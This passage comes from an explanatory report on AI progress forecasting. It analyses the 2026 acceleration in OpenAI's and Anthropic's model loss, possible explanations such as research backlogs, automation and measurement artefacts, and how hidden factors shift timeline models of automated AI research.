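| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
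| Model behind the mathematical results | 2026 | about 0.76 |

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, plotted the losses against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than it looks, mainly because its denominator, the old slope, is very small. If the old slope were 0.035 instead of 0.022, the ratio would drop to about 4.5 with the same 2026 data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

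Most of the early period's fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months after ChatGPT. The loss barely changed in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4.5 was an exception, reaching 0.876 a year before the breakpoint, but OpenAI's later models went back to a loss close to GPT-4's. Some of the fall in early 2026 therefore only returned the loss to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a larger model.

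The lowest loss OpenAI had reached fell by about 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5. If the model at 0.76 dates from about September 2026, the decline from GPT-4.5 to that model was about 0.075 a year, only one and a half times as fast. This is a crude calculation from three points, but it shows that much of the break depends on treating GPT-4.5 as an exception.

### How much effective compute the break implies

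A standard scaling law predicts the opposite of an acceleration. Take the law with a floor from earlier, L = E + A/C^α, and let C be effective compute growing at a steady exponential rate r. The speed at which loss falls is then

α · r · (L − E)

As the loss approaches the floor, L − E shrinks and progress slows. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the product of the exponent α and the growth rate of effective compute r must therefore have risen more than sevenfold.

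How surprising that is depends on the loss floor, which Pachocki says nobody knows. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow in a year to produce each slope, assuming an exponent of 0.10 and a starting loss of 0.90.

| Assumed floor | Growth needed for the old slope | Growth needed for the 2026 slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 times | 6.7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 20 times |
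| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 140 times |

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which lies between the first two figures in the last column. If the floor is low, 2026 was a fairly normal year and the unusual period came before it, when OpenAI's loss fell as if effective compute were hardly growing. If the floor is high, the 2026 pace is far beyond earlier trends. The exponent matters just as much, because halving it squares every number in the table, so the 6.7 becomes 45. A forecaster cannot determine from loss figures alone which of these cases applies to OpenAI.

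### A backlog of research and compute

In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. It gives no breakdown or method for calculating one.

The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more specific version of this story. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the underlying problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and trained on a large stock of compute that it had not been able to use before. The main evidence is a public statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date is close to METR's breakpoint.

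The timing of the later models also fits, though less firmly. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model that shared its pretraining, produced the mathematical results. That model would have come five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates are that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for one or two further increases in scale.

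A rough calculation suggests that a backlog could be big enough to explain the fall in loss. Suppose that effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, but none of the growth reached OpenAI's base models for two years. When two years of growth arrive at once, effective compute rises by a factor of 12 × 12 = 144. The loss then falls from 0.90 to 0.74 with an exponent of 0.10 and a floor of 0.5, or to 0.70 with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. Both are below the observed 0.76, so a backlog could account for the whole fall without any speedup in research. The inputs are guesses, though, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute its runs used.

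gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without claiming that it is definitely true, and criticises METR's post for omitting it. The criticism is fair as far as the fit goes. A two-segment line on release dates has no way to distinguish faster progress from delayed progress, because a company that releases two years of improvements in six months produces a flat stretch followed by a steep one.

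Research on what better model recipes contribute makes this explanation more believable. In the experiment described earlier from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, by Patel and Han (2026), improvements to the model recipe saved much less compute in small runs than better data did. But Patel and Han argue that compute savings understate what those improvements did. Long runs on very large clusters tend to break because gradients (the signals the optimiser uses to change each parameter) explode or vanish, memory runs out, or training becomes too slow to finish. Much research on models is valuable because it removes these obstacles, which makes larger amounts of compute usable. Such a fix would barely change the loss of a small model but could abruptly lower the loss of the next large one.

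Some of the accumulated methods may also help more at larger scale, as the MIT team found for the move from LSTMs to transformers. If so, applying them together with a jump in compute would lower the loss further than either would alone.

The backlog story can be tested, because it implies that the fast pace should not last. Once OpenAI has used up the stored research and idle compute, its loss should fall only as fast as new research and compute arrive.

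### How much did automation contribute?

The alternative explanation that worries people most is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. If so, the steep slope could continue or get steeper. Pachocki argues that AI could bring pretraining research a rush of results like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027.

Research automation probably came too late to have started the break. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on its internal use of coding agents, estimates that in March 2026 agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight. The research behind a base model that appeared in March was mostly done in 2025, when agents were weaker still.

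By October the figures were 46% and 35%, so the argument is less convincing for later models. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on 35% of those that involved launching one. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep these tools for three months. These figures measure how useful the agents are to researchers, and there is no agreed way to convert them into a change in loss. OpenAI does say that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

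According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a METR study of Anthropic attributed a much higher share of a recent speed-up, about 80%, to AI's help with research. However, that estimate is for capability scores rather than loss, and for a different company.

Delayed research and compute may have caused the first drop, and automation may explain part of what followed. A single slope fitted to the whole period after February 2026 would average the two effects, so a forecaster could not tell from it whether the first effect was later fading or the second was growing.

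### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how it was measured. The tokeniser, the size of the test set and the kind of text in it could each distort the curve in a different way.

OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o matters because loss is an average per token. As an invented example, suppose that the old tokeniser cuts a file of code into 300 tokens and the new one into 285. At a loss of 0.91 per token, GPT-4's total loss on the file is 273. At 0.904 per token, GPT-4o's total is about 258, which is nearly 6% lower, although the two published numbers differ by less than 1%. Averaged over the old tokeniser's 300 tokens, GPT-4o's loss would be 0.859.

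If OpenAI did not correct for the tokeniser change, its loss fell faster before 2026 than the chart shows. In this example, the drop from GPT-3.5 to o3 would be 0.133 instead of 0.088. The break would be smaller but would not disappear, because the tokeniser would have to change again around February 2026 to produce the steep fall there. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested comparing companies by bits per byte. This measure avoids the problem because it divides the total loss by the length of the text.

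OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data of this kind, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is too big to be random error unless the test set is tiny. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of about 2, the standard error of the average over 50,000 tokens is about 0.009. The real error would be larger because tokens in the same file are not independent, but most of it would cancel when comparing models because they are all tested on the same text. The error could still affect the exact position of the breakpoint or the order of models with similar losses.

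The choice of text is harder to dismiss. A developer who adds more code to the training mixture will see a lower loss on code, whether or not the model has improved at predicting other things. OpenAI, like its rivals, has good commercial reasons to train on more code, and if it did so around the start of 2026, part of the break would be a change in the data mixture. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, which uses OpenAI's tokeniser, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, so at least one other developer has gone below OpenAI's old trend. This makes a leak of test text into OpenAI's training data a less likely explanation, although Microsoft also had access to the test set and may have put just as much code in its training mixture.

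Capability indices show no matching break, which could suggest that the break in the loss trend is an artefact. METR researchers offered another explanation on 5 December, as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. According to Techkoll, they propose that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise scores even when loss hardly changes. On this account, OpenAI's models relied on lower loss and better token use in different proportions at different times, so the indices could keep rising steadily both when loss was flat and when it was falling.

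### Anthropic's curve

A second company's losses can help separate industry-wide causes from those inside OpenAI. Other developers' losses should show a similar break at about the same time if a new public method or a better supply of chips caused it, but not necessarily if OpenAI was working through its own backlog.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR compared it with OpenAI's and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two series use different text, so their slopes are not directly comparable.

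Ratios within Anthropic's series are safer. Using the values that 机器之心 reported, loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to 0.250 for Fable 5 (June 2026), or about 0.022 a year. The match with OpenAI's old slope is a coincidence, since the units differ. Loss then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.06 a year, which is two to three times as fast. This estimate depends on three models and on dates that may be months away from when pretraining finished, so it can only support METR's cautious wording.

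The comparison fits the backlog account reasonably well, since OpenAI had the flat stretch and a sharp break, while Anthropic had no flat stretch and a milder break. Capability scores have also shown breaks specific to one company, with nostalgebraist finding that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about a year apart. But Anthropic's loss did start to fall faster, and a backlog can't explain that if Anthropic never had one. Some shared cause, such as automation or more compute, probably contributed to both breaks.

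Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which is a reason to doubt that compute explains most of the break. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many, as IT之家 notes, used far fewer. Public estimates had typically been too high. This changes how a forecaster would divide effective compute between its parts, because if Anthropic reached a given loss with less physical compute than outsiders assumed, its methods and data must have improved more than they assumed.

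Kaplan does not separate better training text from better methods, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown. His statement is also weak evidence about OpenAI, whose compute per run may have followed a different path. But Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it for the experiments that find better methods. If so, a compute shortage would slow algorithmic progress some time later.

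### Five months or three years

Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. The limits he proposes would hold until companies can monitor their models better. How soon a company would reach one of these limits depends heavily on what caused the break.

| Assumption | Fall per year | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 pace continues | 0.156 | about 5 months | about 6 months |
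| The average pace since GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | about 1 year | about 16 months |
| The pace before 2026 returns | 0.022 | about 2.7 years | about 3.6 years |

The middle row treats the slow years and the fast months as one process that OpenAI interrupted and then resumed. The backlog account would suggest this row if OpenAI has now caught up and keeps investing at the same rate. If the backlog instead lasts another three months before the old pace returns, the loss reaches 0.70 after about 14 months.

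Neither of METR's lines can continue indefinitely. At a fall of 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.76 would reach zero in under five years, which would require code that a model could predict with complete certainty. The steep line must therefore flatten at some point, but nobody can say when without knowing the lowest achievable loss. Pachocki expects progress on loss to slow near that floor but each small gain there to bring a larger gain in intelligence, so abilities could keep improving even as the curve flattens.

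The internal model that METR left out of its fit has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, which is some evidence that frontier loss has kept falling. But the internal model has no release date, so there is no obvious date at which to plot it, and moving it by a few months would change the slope.

OpenAI could answer much of this question with data it already has. Training compute for each of the 13 models would show whether the runs stayed about the same size until 2026 and then jumped, as gw supposes. The dates when pretraining finished would be a better time axis than release dates. Results on ordinary prose, in bits per byte, would show how much of the fall in loss is specific to code and to the tokeniser.

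The most informative evidence would be the small runs that developers do before a large one. If OpenAI has fitted one scaling law to its 2024 recipe and another to its 2026 recipe, using the same test text, the two curves would show how much of the fall in loss came from the recipe, how much came from scale, and whether the newer recipe has a larger exponent. Without such curves, the main test will be the next few base models from Anthropic and OpenAI, because the backlog account predicts a slowdown at OpenAI during 2027 and the automation account does not.

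## How do hidden factors change forecast dates?

Most forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone multiply the physical compute developers are expected to use each year by the expected gain from algorithmic progress, then find the year in which this effective compute passes a threshold for the milestone. The physical compute, the gain and the threshold are each estimated from a fit or trend that omits some factors, so a hidden factor in any of them can move the date.

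### From compute to a date

Early forecasters based the threshold on the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts its history of forecasting with Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared computers with the number of operations a brain performs per second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute. Its median date for AI with an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050.

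Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, derived its compute threshold from a scaling law. The reducible loss measures how far a model's text differs from human text, so if it halves, a judge needs about twice as much text to tell the two apart. Halving it takes 49 to 88 times the compute, depending on whether the Chinchilla law's compute exponent is 0.178 or 0.155. If the milestone requires convincing text a thousand times longer, the loss must halve about ten times, and the two exponents give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 320. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, this difference moves the forecast date by two and a half years.

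### Turning a shortfall into a delay

If a forecast overstates the effective compute available in the target year, the milestone arrives late by the time that growth takes to make up the difference:

delay in years = log(shortfall) / log(yearly growth)

At fourfold yearly growth, a fourfold shortfall like the one in the invented data-quality example causes a one-year delay. The table shows the delay for other cases.

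| Yearly growth | Twofold shortfall | Fourfold shortfall | Tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3.1 | 6.2 | 10.3 |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Forecasters often convert an amount of progress into years using a single round number. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that AI software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI automates AI research. It calls this 6 to 16 years' worth of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Those are years at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve about eight times faster once the automation happens, so the calendar time would be shorter.

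The formula must use the growth rate that holds after the hidden factor changes. In the earlier estimate, which assumed data stops improving, effective compute fell short of the forecast by a factor of 3.3 after five years. Making up that shortfall at the slower rate of fivefold a year takes about nine months.

When an omitted factor speeds up, the forecast date is too late. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute will reach a threshold of 1,728 times today's level in three years. If methods start improving sixfold a year instead, it will reach the threshold in 2.3 years. Something like this happened to the Full Takeoff Model, in which Tom Davidson added AI's help with AI research to Cotra's method. Its original forecast was 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything. Compute and algorithms both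 improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and AI Futures Project reports that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### How fast do methods improve?

The multiplier for algorithmic progress is one of the least certain inputs. Anson Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

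score = k·log(compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k within families of models that share a recipe, and then measured how fast b rose among frontier models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The average of the three families gave about sixfold a year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
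|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A thousandfold efficiency gain would take about five years at fourfold a year, four at sixfold and a little over two at twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 slope but found no clear reason to exclude it. Whitfill and colleagues suspected an imbalance between model size and data in the same family, which may partly explain the slope. Such an imbalance would hold back the largest model and so lower k, and the formula would then attribute to methods progress that compute would otherwise explain.

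The split between k and b matters to the forecast mainly if compute stops growing. While both trends continue, the forecast can extend the past rise in the frontier score of about 0.55 a year, whatever caused it. If compute stops growing, methods alone would add about 0.3 a year by the central estimate, but the range across the families is 0.1 to 0.5, so the same history is consistent with progress slowing to a fifth of its pace or continuing almost unchanged.

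Other estimates differ at least as much. Cunningham and colleagues list improvement rates of three times a year for pretraining, and 3.5 and 10 times a year for pretraining and later training combined. The combined figures include factors that the pretraining figure leaves out, such as better reinforcement learning, which may not keep improving at the same rate as pretraining.

### Two timeline models and their net terms

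The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a benchmark to set the threshold in its current model. The main early milestone is the Automated Coder, a system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The group extends the trend in METR's time horizon, guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and works out the corresponding effective compute. The model then simulates when effective compute will reach that level, allowing for growth in compute and staff and for AI's help with research.

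The conversion from time horizon to effective compute combines the effect of compute with the effects of other changes over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that horizons grow 7.6-fold a year while effective compute grows tenfold, and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon 1,000 times today's. Extrapolating the trend puts that milestone 3.4 years away, at about 2,500 times today's effective compute. But if a third of the past growth in horizons (measured in doublings) came from the one-off introduction of reasoning models, the milestone would need about 130,000 times today's effective compute, and the forecast would be 1.7 years too early.

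The model also includes data in a net term, because it implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, partly to allow for data bottlenecks and partly to allow for unknown mistakes. Lifland put the 10th percentile in 2027 and the 90th in 2085.

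The model's history shows how much omitted factors can move a forecast date. With median parameters, the AI 2027 model had predicted a superhuman coder, a similar but more demanding milestone, in January 2027. The December 2025 model moved that date to December 2031. AI Futures Project divides the five-year shift roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon | 1 year |
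| Smaller speed-up from AI's help with research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

Part of the two-year change corrected an unnoticed assumption in the older model, that software gains never get harder to find. Under that assumption, a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate. The group says that changes like these moved its forecasts more than new evidence about AI did.

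Thomas Kwa built a simpler alternative, with eight parameters instead of 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has two equations, which can be written

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C·S))^v)

S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of increase. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the formula divides L by 1 − f. The exponent β sets how quickly further gains get harder. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast that share rises afterwards.

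The term S is the net effect of architecture, training settings, data and everything else that lets the same compute achieve more. It starts out growing fivefold a year. Physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year at first. The term v combines everything that determines how capability turns into finished research work, and Kwa allows 1/v to range from 1.5 to 4.2.

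Going from half the tasks to 99% of them requires multiplying effective compute by 99^(1/v). The table shows how long that would take at steady growth, first with Kwa's fivefold software gains and then with threefold gains.

| 1/v | Increase needed | Years at fivefold software gains | Years at threefold software gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1,000 times | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 2.85 | about 490,000 times | 5.1 | 6.4 |
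| 4.2 | about 240 million times | 7.5 | 9.4 |

These figures are rough because the full model also lets automation speed up research and lets compute growth slow after 2029. They still show why Kwa finds that the date depends most on v and β. Varying 1/v across its allowed range moves the date by almost five years, while varying the software growth rate moves it by one or two.

Kwa's median for 99% automation is in 2032, and Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa also takes the result as a sign that the AI Futures Project's conclusions hold up in a simpler model. That is fair for the model's structure, but the two models are not independent evidence about the date, because Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses taken partly from other timeline models. Kwa also doubts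 that anyone could test the model on past data, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

### Can research effort replace compute?

Kwa's formula multiplies human effort by compute (a Cobb-Douglas function), so doubling the effective number of researchers always speeds up research by the same proportion, however scarce compute is. Alternatively, research could eventually stall because the extra researchers lack the compute to run experiments.

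The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function, higher when the inputs replace each other more easily, and 0 when they work only in fixed proportions. The table shows what happens if research labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same, with equal weights on the two inputs.

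| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.87 | about 7 times |
| 0 | none |

The top and bottom rows both come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who used yearly data on AI companies' staff and compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute as the total available for research, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they measured it as the number of experiments a company could run near the frontier scale. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so the second estimate amounts to zero.

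The results differ because the largest training runs have grown too. A company with ten times the compute can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before if each one also needs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute as a control should not change the estimate if total research compute is the right measure. An omitted factor would produce such a gap between the two estimates. They also warn that cause and effect are hard to separate because companies scaled up while prices were changing.

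Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* objects to the formula because it describes how inputs combine at one moment, while the dispute is about a feedback loop that develops over time.

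Kwa replies that the choice matters little for the dates. In simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, compute per human or AI coder stays about constant. If labour and compute both grow a hundredfold, every row of the table gives a hundredfold increase in output. Compute per coder changes most, by 10 to 100 times, in the fastest simulations, so bottlenecks would mainly delay the earliest dates. The AI Futures Project uses an elasticity of about 0.87, close to Kwa's.

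Substitution matters more for whether AI progress could speed itself up without extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the gain in ECI points per unit of log efficiency, which they put at about 6.5

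The paper assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first number is 1. For acceleration to sustain itself, each ECI point must then raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI over a period in which its models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. The paper calls the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate and concludes that self-sustaining acceleration was not under way.

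That conclusion depends on the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress. With the sixfold estimate, the first number becomes log 6 / log 3, or 1.63, and the requirement falls from 15% to 9.4%. With a tenfold estimate it falls to 7.3%, below the reported gain. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months. Companies do not publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, so outsiders cannot calculate the growth in total effort. The third number also depends on better algorithms helping as much as extra compute would, which is false if their benefits depend on scale.

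### Trends fitted to the calendar

Some forecasters leave out compute and extend a line through capability scores plotted against release date, which serves as a proxy for all inputs combined. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with its capability score, then converts the result into time horizons using a formula that explains 85% of the variation between models. A score increase of 0.55 a year corresponds to time horizons growing 7.6-fold a year. Extending the line to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

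The same method applied in September 2024 would have predicted too little progress over the following year, because reasoning models arrived and companies adopted them quickly. Ho and colleagues later found a bend in the line in spring 2024, after which scores rose 1.95 times as fast. However, when they tested the bend detector on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. A single detection is therefore a reason to investigate, but weak evidence of acceleration.

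Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The team fitted each curve to the earlier models and checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

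Several faster-than-linear curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The curves almost agree over six months but diverge over ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures Model's developers, found that replacing accelerating growth in time horizons with steady exponential growth moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder milestone five years later, to 2034. Kwa left time horizons out of the simpler model because, Kwa reports, the parameter controlling this acceleration can move the same milestone from 2028 to 2049.

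The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The fourth measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not have shown up. The three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from which tasks developers chose to train on.

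Kokotajlo similarly attributed the faster trend since 2024 to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. They cannot keep scaling it at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute, so Kokotajlo expected growth to slow within a year or two of December 2025.

### Why did Anthropic's progress speed up?

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined whether Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 11-week investigation found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the speed-up to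 AI, found that AI's share of the speed-up grew over time, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

The competing explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI and got the same jump. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reads much of the public record as Anthropic catching up with the frontier. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not show how much of it came from AI. These inputs include experiments, staff and purchased data, so ruling out training compute does not rule them out.

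The explanations overlap, because reinforcement learning makes models better research assistants and those assistants can help build the next training tasks, but they lead to different forecast dates. Suppose a milestone is two years away at the doubled pace, or four at the old one. If AI assistance caused the speed-up and continues, two years is a cautious estimate. If late reinforcement learning caused it and the effect lasts another six months, the milestone is three and a half years away.

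Reports from Anthropic's staff are some evidence for AI assistance. Users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. These figures overstate the effect on the company because research also needs compute. In Kwa's formula, a 12-fold rise in effective labour would speed up software progress 1.9-fold if labour's exponent were 0.26, which is within Kwa's range. The match is loose because most of the year's progress came before that model existed.

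The report surprised several forecasters. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The data from public models alone could still be explained by a one-off jump from one model, Claude Mythos, on an unchanged trend. Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that explanation much less plausible. Whether Mythos appears to be above the trend also depends on the index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports outside estimates that Mythos was on the existing trend on Epoch AI's index. He also judged at the time that AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration.

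Outsiders cannot determine what drove the speed-up because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that it is hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions on commercial grounds and said the details could help others go faster.

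### Benchmark hours and working hours

Naam objects more broadly that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their internal agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

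A constant gap of this kind delays a milestone by a fixed amount. If horizons grow 7.6-fold a year, a 33-fold gap adds a delay of 1.7 years. Part of the gap also comes from whose working time sets the horizon. METR bases its horizons on the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining 3.3-fold gap would add only about seven months. METR acknowledges other gaps between benchmarks and real work. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests of a popular coding benchmark.

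A growing gap would matter much more, because it changes the slope. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. Starting from 16 minutes, a horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year reaches a 40-hour working week in about two and a half years, while one that triples each year takes about four and a half.

Four months of data from one company cannot establish the slower rate, and the result also depends on the success rate chosen. By October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, so a 50% horizon would be much longer than 16 minutes. Researchers also give agents harder and vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

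The AI Futures Project had warned that benchmark horizons might exceed real ones, and it allows for this by requiring a longer horizon for the Automated Coder. This corrects for a constant gap but not a growing one. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that good studies of how much AI speeds up coding, repeated every six months, would provide a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, but nobody had produced such a series.
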